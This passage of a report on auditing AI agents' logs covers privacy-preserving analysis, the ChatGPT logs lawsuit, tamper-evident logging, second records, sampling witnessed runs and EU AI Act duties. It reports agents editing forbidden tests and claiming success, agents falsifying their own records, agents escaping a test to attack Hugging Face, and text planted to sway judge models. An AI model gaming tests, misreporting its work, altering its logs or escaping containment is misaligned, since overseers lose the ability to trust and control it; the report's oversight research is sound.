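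Microsoft has used a simpler method on conversations with its Bing Copilot chatbot. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), filters removed identifiers before the researchers received the data, models then labelled the conversations, and the analysis used only the labels and simple measurements. Every published figure covers more than 200 users.

### What the summaries leave out

Minimum group sizes can hide the behaviour an auditor is trying to count. In the invented example of Company E, users forbade test edits in 4% of coding runs, and the agent disobeyed in 0.15% of those. A sample of 250,000 runs would include about 10,000 with that instruction, and the agent would disobey in about 15 of them. With a minimum group size of 50, the auditor would not see those 15. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

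A summary may also lose the order of events. For the invoice run, "fixed a failing test" would leave out the programmer's instruction and the agent's disobedience. A facet recording whether the agent had edited a test after the user forbade it would preserve the important part, but only if a researcher had thought to define it.

The outside groups also couldn't read the conversations to check whether Claude had labelled them correctly, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

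Anthropic warns that when Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". The accuracy figures from 2024 concern topics, so they don't show how well the tool judges behaviour. Anthropic recommends fixed categories over open-ended clusters for measuring how common something is. Fixed categories would suit a count of forbidden edits, but someone would still have to read a sample of transcripts to correct the count for the judge model's mistakes.

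When Anthropic's own safety staff look for abuse, they run Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. This is how they found a network of automated accounts using Claude to write search-engine spam. An auditor looking for a handful of serious failures would need similar access.

### Adding noise

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions and on attackers having limited means. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that the published result be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data went into it:

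Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are two sets of logs that differ only in one person's data, M is the procedure that produces the published result, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Including a person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, and about 1.1 times as likely if ε is 0.1. Many systems use a slightly weaker version that adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side.

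For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most one person could change the count, divided by ε. About 95% of the time, the noise is at most three times the scale in either direction.

Suppose Company E counts at most ten runs per person and sets ε to 1. The noise then has a scale of 10, and the published counts would usually be within 30 of the true counts.

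| Invented example | True count | Published count, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden edits to tests | 600 | 570 to 630 |
| Deleted customer databases | 3 | −27 to 33 |
| A behaviour that never occurred | 0 | −30 to 30 |

The noise barely affects the rate of forbidden edits, which would come out between 0.14% and 0.16%. But it makes three database deletions nearly indistinguishable from none. A published count of 30 or more would appear 3.4% of the time with three deletions and 2.5% of the time with none.

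The company could reduce the noise by counting affected people instead of runs, since each person could then change the count by only one. The published figure would usually be within three of the true count, but three deletions would still be hard to distinguish from none.

Heavy users make the problem worse. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that a person with several conversations can affect both the clustering and many of the counts that follow. If Company E wanted to protect a whole business customer with 5,000 relevant runs, the scale of the noise would rise to 5,000, much larger than even the count of 600 forbidden edits. Each further query also weakens the guarantee. Ten queries, each with an ε of 1, add up to an ε of 10 in the worst case, which allows the probability of a result to differ by a factor of about 22,000 depending on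 whether the protected records are included.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers built these ideas into a tool similar to Clio. The tool adds noise when it forms clusters and counts their keywords, then writes descriptions from the keywords that remain. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Google had applied it to real conversations about generating images. In earlier tests, evaluators preferred some of its summaries to ones made without the privacy protection. The drawback for an auditor is that uncommon categories tend to disappear, because such systems release only the categories that pass a noisy selection (*SHIP*, 2026).

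Noisy counts could work well for comparing how often two developers' agents make forbidden edits, but someone has to read the transcripts to confirm cases of deleted databases. A few evaluators could do this on the developer's premises and publish only the number they confirm. Even an exact count of three might expose a customer if a bank's outage had been in the news that month, so the evaluators might have to delay publishing the count or make it less precise.

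### The ChatGPT logs in court

The largest known transfer of chat logs to outsiders came from a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces or replaces their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

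The news organisations first asked OpenAI for 120 million logs (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and they accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind and proposed to search the sample for the publishers' works and hand over only the matching chats. Wang rejected this and in November ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed.

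OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). It also argued that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' content. Wang refused to reconsider her order in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026.

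The judges considered the seemingly unrelated chats relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with the original works. An auditor needs unselected runs for a similar reason, as OpenAI's first search for signs of the Hugging Face attack showed.

Stein acknowledged that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards were enough: the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the logs. Stein also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose calls were wiretapped, because the users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that only the lawyers may see much of the data. That restriction probably protects users more than removing names does, given what Li found that same month.

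Wang went further in March, ordering OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The news organisations have also asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their claim that OpenAI deleted chat logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search for their content. OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order. The sanctions could stop OpenAI from using the 20-million-chat sample in its defence, Moreno reported in August (*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

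The case shows that a court can force a developer to hand over 20 million private conversations, and that privacy objections may change the terms without preventing the transfer. But it sets a limited precedent for safety audits, because the publishers got the logs to prove a legal claim, and their lawyers can't pass them to a researcher who wants to study something else. The chats also date from December 2022 to November 2024, before most people used agents, and exclude business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

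### Whose permission is needed?

Anthropic's pilot also excluded business and API customers. When a bank uses a model, the developer usually handles personal data on the bank's behalf, so under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation it may generally use that data only as the bank instructs. The contract may also require the developer to keep source code, plans and personal data confidential. Even with the bank's permission, the developer might not be free to give transcripts to an evaluator, because the bank may have obligations to customers whose details appear in them.

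The regulation doesn't apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to release statistics instead of logs. Anthropic checks its releases against three tests from draft European guidelines, which ask whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere or infer something specific about an individual. A count of forbidden edits can pass these tests, but a long transcript often fails them even with the names removed.

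Consent can allow fuller sharing, but people have to understand what they are agreeing to. When Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the interviews, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the AI interviewer had assured some participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists had also criticised colleagues, and those colleagues had not consented to the release. Anthropic states that it may share responses from interviews after 23 March 2026 with outside researchers or journalists, in line with the choices participants make during the session.

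People can also donate their own chat histories to researchers, as WildChat's users did. But volunteers may not be typical users, and a programmer can't donate an employer's code.

Employers whose staff use AI agents could donate the logs, and may be the most useful donors. A software company that uses both Claude and OpenAI's coding agents has transcripts of both working for the same programmers on the same code. It could remove its customers' details and let an evaluator read the rest under a confidentiality agreement, without asking either developer for the logs. The evaluator could then count how often each agent edited a test after the same people had told it not to. The transcripts would lack any hidden chains of thought, and one company's experience might not apply elsewhere.

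## Can a shared log be trusted?

An employer that donated its agents' transcripts would have little reason to alter them, but a developer supplying records of its own product could lose customers if the product compared poorly with others. Even an honest developer's records can mislead, because software drops messages, old transcripts expire, and an agent may be able to write to its own log.

| Cause | When | Result | What helps |
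|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks flattering dates, samples or settings | Before the run, or when handing over the logs | True entries that aren't typical | Rules agreed in advance; a sample the auditor draws |
| Developer edits or deletes entries | After the run | False or missing entries | A tamper-evident log with an outside anchor |
| Agent alters its own record | During the run | False or missing entries | Recording outside the agent's reach |
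| User or outsider plants text meant for the judge model | During the run | True entries with wrong labels | People reading a sample; a second judge |
| Resets, software faults, short retention | During or after the run | Missing entries | Records held by somebody else |

### True entries, misleading selection

A developer can mislead an auditor without changing any entries. It could supply logs from a quiet month, or from customers who rarely give their agents dangerous tools.

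Audits of AI models have a similar weakness. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), a company that trains many versions of a model and discloses only the most flattering one can pass most kinds of audit. Even retraining the model from the same code and data wouldn't expose this selection, because the chosen version did come from them. The paper proposes that the company register beforehand how it will choose a model, so that auditors can check the code and data against that plan. For logs, the two sides could agree on the dates, kinds of use and settings before either knows the results.

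Data collected under unusual settings can mislead readers even when nobody chose the settings for that purpose. In autumn 2020 academics ran an experiment on Facebook's news feed, which the company had temporarily changed to limit false claims of voter fraud around the US election. Their paper did not account for the change, so readers may have concluded that the normal feed spread less misinformation than it did. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not widely discussed them. Meta, Facebook's owner, said it had been forthcoming.

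A company can also clean up the places where it expects an auditor to look. According to internal documents cited in a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta worked out which search terms Japanese regulators were using to find scams in its public ad library. Staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found, until the searches turned up none for four days in a row. The documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

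Meta deleted ads from both its platforms and its ad library, but it concentrated the deletions where regulators were searching. Their searches therefore no longer gave a fair sample of its advertising, although Meta said nothing was misleading because the ads were gone from its platforms too. A developer that can watch an auditor search its logs would have the same opportunity to skew the sample.

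### Gaps that nobody intended

Facebook's best-known data failure seems to have been an accident. Through Social Science One, an academic consortium, it gave researchers data on how people interacted with links. The data was supposed to cover all US users, but The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (September 2021) reported that it covered only about half of them, those whose political leanings Facebook could tell from the pages they used.

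Researchers had used Facebook's data for two years without noticing the error. Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the data with a separate report Facebook had published on its most popular posts. Facebook apologised. Some researchers said they had lost months of work, and one apparently suspected sabotage.

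Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to their own study, repeated their analysis with the missing users restored, and the estimated share of clicks going to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which counts against a cover-up. But the missing half of the users differed from the rest in the behaviour being studied, and the researchers could not have known the direction of the error before they saw the full data.

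*TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports a similar fault in TikTok's official data service for researchers, which returned inaccurate details about some videos and omitted others that anyone could watch on the site. The company appeared to fix the fault in September 2024. Researchers studying that year's European elections were among those who noticed it. *WhichTok?* (2026) describes how one team found missing videos by comparing the service's results with TikTok's public web pages.

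Agent logs can look complete even when they have gaps. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a widely used coding scaffold called SWE-agent exactly as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the scaffold rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Transcripts from 19 of 28 runs with one model lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and the researchers discovered the gaps only because they had kept a separate record. Across 365 unaltered records from five scaffolds, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

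### Interference during a run

Agents sometimes falsify the record, as OpenAI's agents did in at least 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators read in August 2026. People outside the company can also interfere, because the judge model reads everything in a transcript, including what the user typed and what the agent read in web pages and files. A user who wanted to hide misuse could include text urging AI readers to treat the run as harmless, and someone who wanted to embarrass a developer could include text urging them to treat it as harmful. If the judge followed such text, the log would still be accurate, because the text was part of the run, but the label would be wrong. Comparing the judge's labels with those of people, or of a judge from another company, can expose this if the sample includes affected runs.

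Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, then asked three AI models and panels of three people whether each version had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records it noticed | Clean records it wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

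The researchers had refined their changes until another model could not pick them out. Cruder changes would be easier to notice, but an auditor can't assume that changes will be crude.

### Making later changes visible

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect changes made to its entries after a given time. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a code.

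In a hash chain, each entry's code is calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. The table shows this for four entries from the run in which an agent edited the invoice test. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Code | Code if someone rewrites entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Leave the tests alone" | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Agent edits the test file | 90bc | 27e6 |
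| 3 | "1 passed" | 5e27 | b90d |
| 4 | "I fixed the bug" | c4d8 | 718a |

If somebody later rewrites entry 2 so that the agent appears to edit a different file, that entry's code changes, and so does every code after it. An auditor who wrote down the original last code, "c4d8", on the day of the run would find that the chain now ends in "718a". The auditor needs only that original code to check the whole log.

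The check is awkward for a large log, though, because an auditor who wants to verify one entry has to work through all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the codes in pairs. Let A, B, C and D be the hashes of the four entries. The tree then has two further levels:

- AB is the hash of A and B together, and CD is the hash of C and D together.
- The root is the hash of AB and CD together.

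To show that entry 2 is in the log, the developer gives the auditor the entry and the hashes A and CD. The auditor hashes the entry to get B, combines A with B to get AB, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, entry 2 is in the log and unchanged. This is called an inclusion proof, and the auditor never sees the other three entries. The developer supplies two hashes for a log of four entries and one more each time the log doubles, so a log of about a million entries needs 20.

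A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor received AB as the root when the log had two entries and now receives a new root for four. The developer supplies CD, and the auditor combines it with AB. If the result matches the new root, the first two entries are still in place and unaltered.

None of this works if the developer holds the only copy of the root, because it could rewrite an entry, recalculate every code and present a log that passes all the checks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that in its own design for agents, only an outside anchor exposes a complete rewrite. An anchor is a copy of the root that the developer can't change, held by an auditor, a time-stamping service or a public register. Outside copies also stop a developer from showing different logs to different auditors, if the auditors compare roots.

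Anchoring could also improve how auditors choose samples. A developer could hand over the root and the number of entries for March before knowing which entries the auditor wants. The auditor would then draw entry numbers at random, and the developer would have to produce exactly those entries, each with an inclusion proof. Under this rule, OpenAI's staff could not have chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of an attack.

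Tamper-evident logs can also be compatible with privacy rules. In aiAuthZ's design, the operator erases the text of old entries but keeps their hashes, and records the erasure in the chain. An auditor can then see that an entry existed and that its text was erased. A short message could still be recovered from its hash, because anyone can hash a list of likely messages and look for a match. Adding random characters to each message before hashing prevents this.

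The methods are old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and efficient tree-shaped logs to Crosby and Wallach. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Crosby and Wallach needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

The largest everyday use of a shared log is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that prove a website's identity. Major browsers reject a certificate without evidence that it has gone to a public log, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless. Agent logs lack this advantage, because an agent's action takes effect whether or not anybody logs it.

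### What Agent Flight Recorder costs

These checks are cheap enough to run on every action an agent takes. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a prototype that intercepts an agent's tool calls and logs eight things about each:

- the action the model proposed
- the guardrails that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
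- its effects
- the sources the agent had read
- the versions of the code involved
- who delegated the task

The log has a place for permissions and safeguards, which other agent formats often lack. It deliberately leaves out the chain of thought because reasoning text differs between models and raises privacy and trade-secret problems, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. An auditor who wanted to know why an agent edited a test would need another record.

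The recorder chains the entries and groups them into batches of 100, each with its own Merkle tree. It combines each batch's root with the previous batch's, then posts the result to a public blockchain, a shared register that no single organisation can rewrite. The operator holds the encrypted text of the entries and can give an auditor the key to one entry without revealing the rest.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer adds. They generated artificial logs of 10,000 events and tampered with them at ten positions.

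| Design | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Second version of the log detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 49 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 48 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed tampering at one position in ten, the last entry, because no later entry depends on it. Only anchoring exposed a second version of the log, since each version was internally consistent. The paper reports that the full system takes about 48 microseconds per event. A plain log takes 20, so the protection adds less than 30. Both the total and the added time are negligible beside a command that takes seconds to run. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing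 a batch.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network and calculated the fees from assumed prices. The cost depends on the number of anchors rather than the number of events, so a developer that anchored its entire log once a minute would pay just over $3 a day on the cheaper network at the same prices, however many agents it ran.

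The less often a log is anchored, the longer someone has to alter recent entries before the outside copy exists. At one event per second, anchoring in batches of 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes. An operator could also delay anchoring on purpose, so somebody has to watch for late roots.

The blockchain may be unnecessary for auditing AI developers, since it is most useful when the parties can't agree on anyone to hold the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a time-stamping service or a shared register may be cheaper and simpler where an auditor is already in place. Each developer could send its roots to METR or a regulator. The trial data also bore little resemblance to a frontier developer's traffic. Apart from the artificial logs, it consisted of five real coding runs with 38 events in total.

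### A sealed log can still be false

Tamper-evident logs let an auditor check whether an entry has changed since it was committed, but not whether it was true when written or whether the log includes everything that happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal because an action that bypasses the recorder is not logged.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a scaffold's log, then made the scaffold leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the chain's check because the scaffold had hashed the false versions from the start. They also had AI models inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

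Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't reveal an action the developer never logged. If an agent obeys every instruction for a month, its developer can keep a signed and anchored log of everything it did. If the agent had also taken one forbidden action that the developer didn't log, the log would be identical, including its hashes. Someone who reads only the log therefore can't tell whether the agent always obeyed.

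Financial auditors have long checked separately whether recorded transactions happened (occurrence) and whether the company recorded every transaction (completeness). To test completeness, they start from outside sources, such as customers' confirmations, and look for matching entries in the books.

### Keeping a second record

For AI agents, the equivalent of a customer's confirmation is a log that the agent and its scaffold can't write to. Dai and colleagues kept such a log at the two points a scaffold has to pass through, recording every model request and reply at one, and every program started and file changed at the other. A simple program compared this independent log with the scaffold's own. An entry found only in the independent log suggests an omission, and one found only in the scaffold's log suggests a fabrication.

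The researchers fixed the rules of comparison before making 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The program caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. In an earlier test on five log formats, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms had one harmless cause, and after the researchers allowed for it and a few others, only one false alarm remained. They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to defeat them. It found a weakness, the researchers repaired it, and all 50 further attempts failed.

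The second record needed to cover both the conversation with the model and the programs that were run. In another experiment, the scaffold gave the model a false test result and logged the same result, so its log matched the second record of the conversation. But the second recorder had also noted how the test program actually ended, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred. All these runs lasted seven minutes at most, so the method still needs to be tested on agents that work for days.

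Whoever operates the second recorder could also rewrite its log. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched. This is a strong check on a company that uses somebody else's model, but it is much weaker when the model's developer is being audited, because the provider's copy is then the developer's own. For customer traffic, a customer's copy can be used to check the developer's. Logs of internal tests are the hardest for an outsider to confirm, because the developer may control the model, the scaffold and the machines.

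If a shared log might be incomplete, an auditor would have to look for traces that the run left elsewhere. Tool providers log the calls they receive, email servers log deliveries, and companies that agents attack have logs of the intrusion. Investigators used the improvised message board at OpenAI to check for gaps in the transcripts.

Anyone comparing an agent's log with other records has to allow for uncertainty. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's signed log contains three such emails for the period, while the firm's mail server shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

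Zhao therefore allows three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. It is supported only if outside records cover every relevant action and show that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. The fourth email is undecidable until a record shows who sent it. If the server that stores approvals had lost its log for that hour, the auditor would need to report the loss and could not treat a missing approval as proof that nobody gave one.

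A developer that claims its agents edited forbidden tests in 0.15% of runs would need to specify in advance which rule it applied, which runs and dates it counted, which records support the figure and who wrote those records. Without a second record, an auditor could show that the true figure was higher by finding extra cases, but could not show that 0.15% was right.

### Attested hardware

If no outsider runs the recorder, an auditor can at least use special hardware to check which program is doing the recording, a process called remote attestation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't easily inspect or change. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a published program that experts have reviewed.

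Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation to protect the gateway that carries an agent's tool calls. At present, the auditor has to trust that the operator never switched the recorder off. With attestation, the auditor could check that the gateway was running the reviewed program, which would log every call it carried. The researchers leave this for future work, so they have not measured how well it performs.

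Attestation covers only agents that use the gateway, so a developer could run a second group of agents on ordinary machines without disclosing them. Tool providers could make this harder by accepting calls only from attested gateways, much as browsers require certificates to be logged. The auditor would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. An attacker who extracted the chip's built-in key could sign a false statement.

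Accurate recording does not guarantee that the logged information is true. If an agent has already tampered with a tool's output before it reaches the gateway, the gateway will record the false result exactly as it received it.

### How many outside records are enough?

An auditor can estimate how much of a log is missing by collecting runs of which somebody else kept a copy, and checking whether the developer's log contains them. If a share p of all runs is missing and the auditor holds n such witnessed runs, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

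1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of runs are missing from the log, the chance that at least one of 300 witnessed runs is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. An auditor who finds all 300 in the log can therefore be fairly confident that less than 1% of runs are missing. Runs that a user deleted, or that the customer's contract barred the developer from keeping, should not count as missing.

The calculation assumes that every witnessed run is as likely to be missing as any other run, and that one loss doesn't make another more likely. But accidental losses often happen together. If a server fault wipes out one afternoon, 300 witnessed runs from other days will all still be in the log, so the check will miss the loss. Spreading the sample over many customers and dates helps.

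Outsiders can check a shared log against runs they have kept themselves, but deliberate omissions can defeat this check. A developer that wanted to look better would leave out its worst runs. If it knew which runs outsiders had kept, it would include all of those, and the check would find nothing missing, however large the sample.

A developer can hide much of its agents' misbehaviour by leaving a small fraction of runs out of the log, even if it doesn't know which runs have witnesses. In the earlier example, Company E's agents made 600 forbidden edits in 400,000 runs. Leaving out 300 of the 600 would halve the company's reported rate but remove only 0.075% of the runs. An auditor who checked a random sample of 300 witnessed runs would have about a 20% chance of finding one missing from the log, and would need to check about 4,000 for a 95% chance.

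Collecting witnessed runs in which the agent misbehaved is far more efficient than sampling runs at random. If half of those witnessed runs are missing from the log, checking five of them gives a 97% chance of finding a gap, because 1 − 0.5^5 is about 0.97. At Company E's rate, a random sample of 300 runs would contain no forbidden edits about 64% of the time. The auditor could collect witnessed runs by asking customers to save the transcript when an agent edits a test against instructions, and to send it to the auditor before complaining to the developer, because a developer that had already received the complaint would know to keep that run in the log.

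Auditors can also plant their own runs by opening ordinary customer accounts, giving the agent tasks, saving everything they send and receive, and later looking for those runs in the developer's log. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, analyse a similar check for audits of whether a model treats two groups of people equally. They show that in an audit of 400 questions, split evenly between the groups, a dishonest company can hide a gap of one percentage point by falsifying only two answers.

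Their formula for catching such a company includes q, the chance that it can't tell a planted question from a real one. Applied to 300 planted runs and a log with 1% of its runs missing, the formula gives:

| Planted runs the developer can't recognise | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| One in ten | 26% |
| None | 0% |

Planted runs therefore need to look like ordinary work, from accounts with a plausible history. Godinot and colleagues propose a way to hide which questions the auditor is using. The company commits to answers for a much larger set of questions, and the auditor then retrieves some of those answers through an encrypted lookup that doesn't reveal which. To be sure of passing, the company would have to falsify many more answers, which would make the cheating easier to detect. An auditor could adapt this to logs by having a developer label 40,000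 runs and secretly checking 400 of the labels.

Planted tasks could also give the auditor examples of misbehaviour it has witnessed, which random samples often lack. The auditor could write many tasks like the invoice bug, where the easiest way to finish is to edit a forbidden test, and keep the runs in which the agent does so. But a developer checking its own logs for signs of testing might notice a cluster of such tasks, so the auditor would have to spread them thinly among ordinary ones.

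## What do laws and voluntary commitments require?

An auditor can check a developer's logs against outside records only if the developer has kept the logs and has to produce them. The clearest legal duty to keep logs is in the EU's AI Act, but it applies to particular uses of AI, such as scoring loan applicants, and doesn't start until December 2027. Regulators already have powers over the frontier developers themselves, but they can't use them to recover a transcript that the developer has deleted.

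| Instrument | Must anyone keep logs? | For how long? | Who may demand them? | Could anyone compare developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Yes, for high-risk systems | At least six months | National authorities | An authority could, but the logs may differ in content |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | These are powers to demand information | No period set | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, inside the AI Office |
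| EU Code of Practice | Signatories keep records of serious incidents | At least five years | The AI Office | Yes, inside the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers keep unredacted versions of the safety documents they publish | Five years | State officials, who also receive incident reports | The public gets anonymised totals |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | Nobody, by law | Only if the companies' assessors use the same methods |
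| FTC demands | OpenAI and Anthropic must preserve what the demands cover | While the inquiry lasts | The FTC | Yes, inside the FTC |
| State subpoenas and California's lawsuit | OpenAI must preserve relevant records | Until the cases end | Attorneys general and the court | No, they concern one company |

### Europe's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. High-risk systems include those put to sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and those in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, which Annex I covers. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the start of the logging duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028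 for Annex I systems.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the log must help to identify situations where the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Makers of other high-risk systems have to decide for themselves which events matter, so two recruitment tools could both comply even if their logs can't be compared. The logging standards now in preparation, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, also leave much of this choice open.

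Article 19 of the Act requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially on personal data, sets a different period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to a guide from the aai-institute. A national authority can demand access to the provider's logs under Article 21 if it gives reasons.

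Six months is much longer than the 30 days that OpenAI keeps ordinary API traffic by default. But the six-month rule would not apply to transcripts from the coding agent that edited the invoice test, because fixing billing software is not a listed use and the agent is therefore in neither high-risk group.

### Two regulators, two sets of records

The logging duty and the powers over frontier models apply to different companies. If a bank builds a loan-scoring tool on Claude and uses it under its own name, the bank has to keep the logs because credit scoring is a high-risk use, and a national authority can ask for them. Anthropic supplies only the general-purpose model, so its duties concern the model's documentation and, for the most capable models, testing, security and serious incidents.

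Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office also oversees systems that developers build on their own models. If Anthropic sold a loan-scoring tool built on its own model, the AI Office could therefore examine both the tool's logs and the model.

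In the bank's case, the AI Office could question Anthropic, but Anthropic may have deleted the transcripts or never stored them. The national authority could get the bank's logs but doesn't supervise the model. A fault that occurred once a month at each of 50 banks might look trivial to every national authority, and the AI Office would learn of it only if somebody combined the cases.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a model's developer to supply documents and other information needed to show that it complies with the Act. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access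 through an API or other technical means, including source code. This access would let the Commission rerun a worrying task, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests later that month. (Mondaq dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August.) One set concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described requests on the same subjects. Euronews connected these to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews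 report, the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

Whether the Act covers those incidents is disputed, because they began in model tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

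Even the Commission's reading would limit what an auditor could learn. The AI Office could ask about the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test and attacked Hugging Face. To calculate how often agents break out, it would also need the transcripts of agents that had the same tasks and did not break out, but it would have a weaker claim to those.

### The Code of Practice

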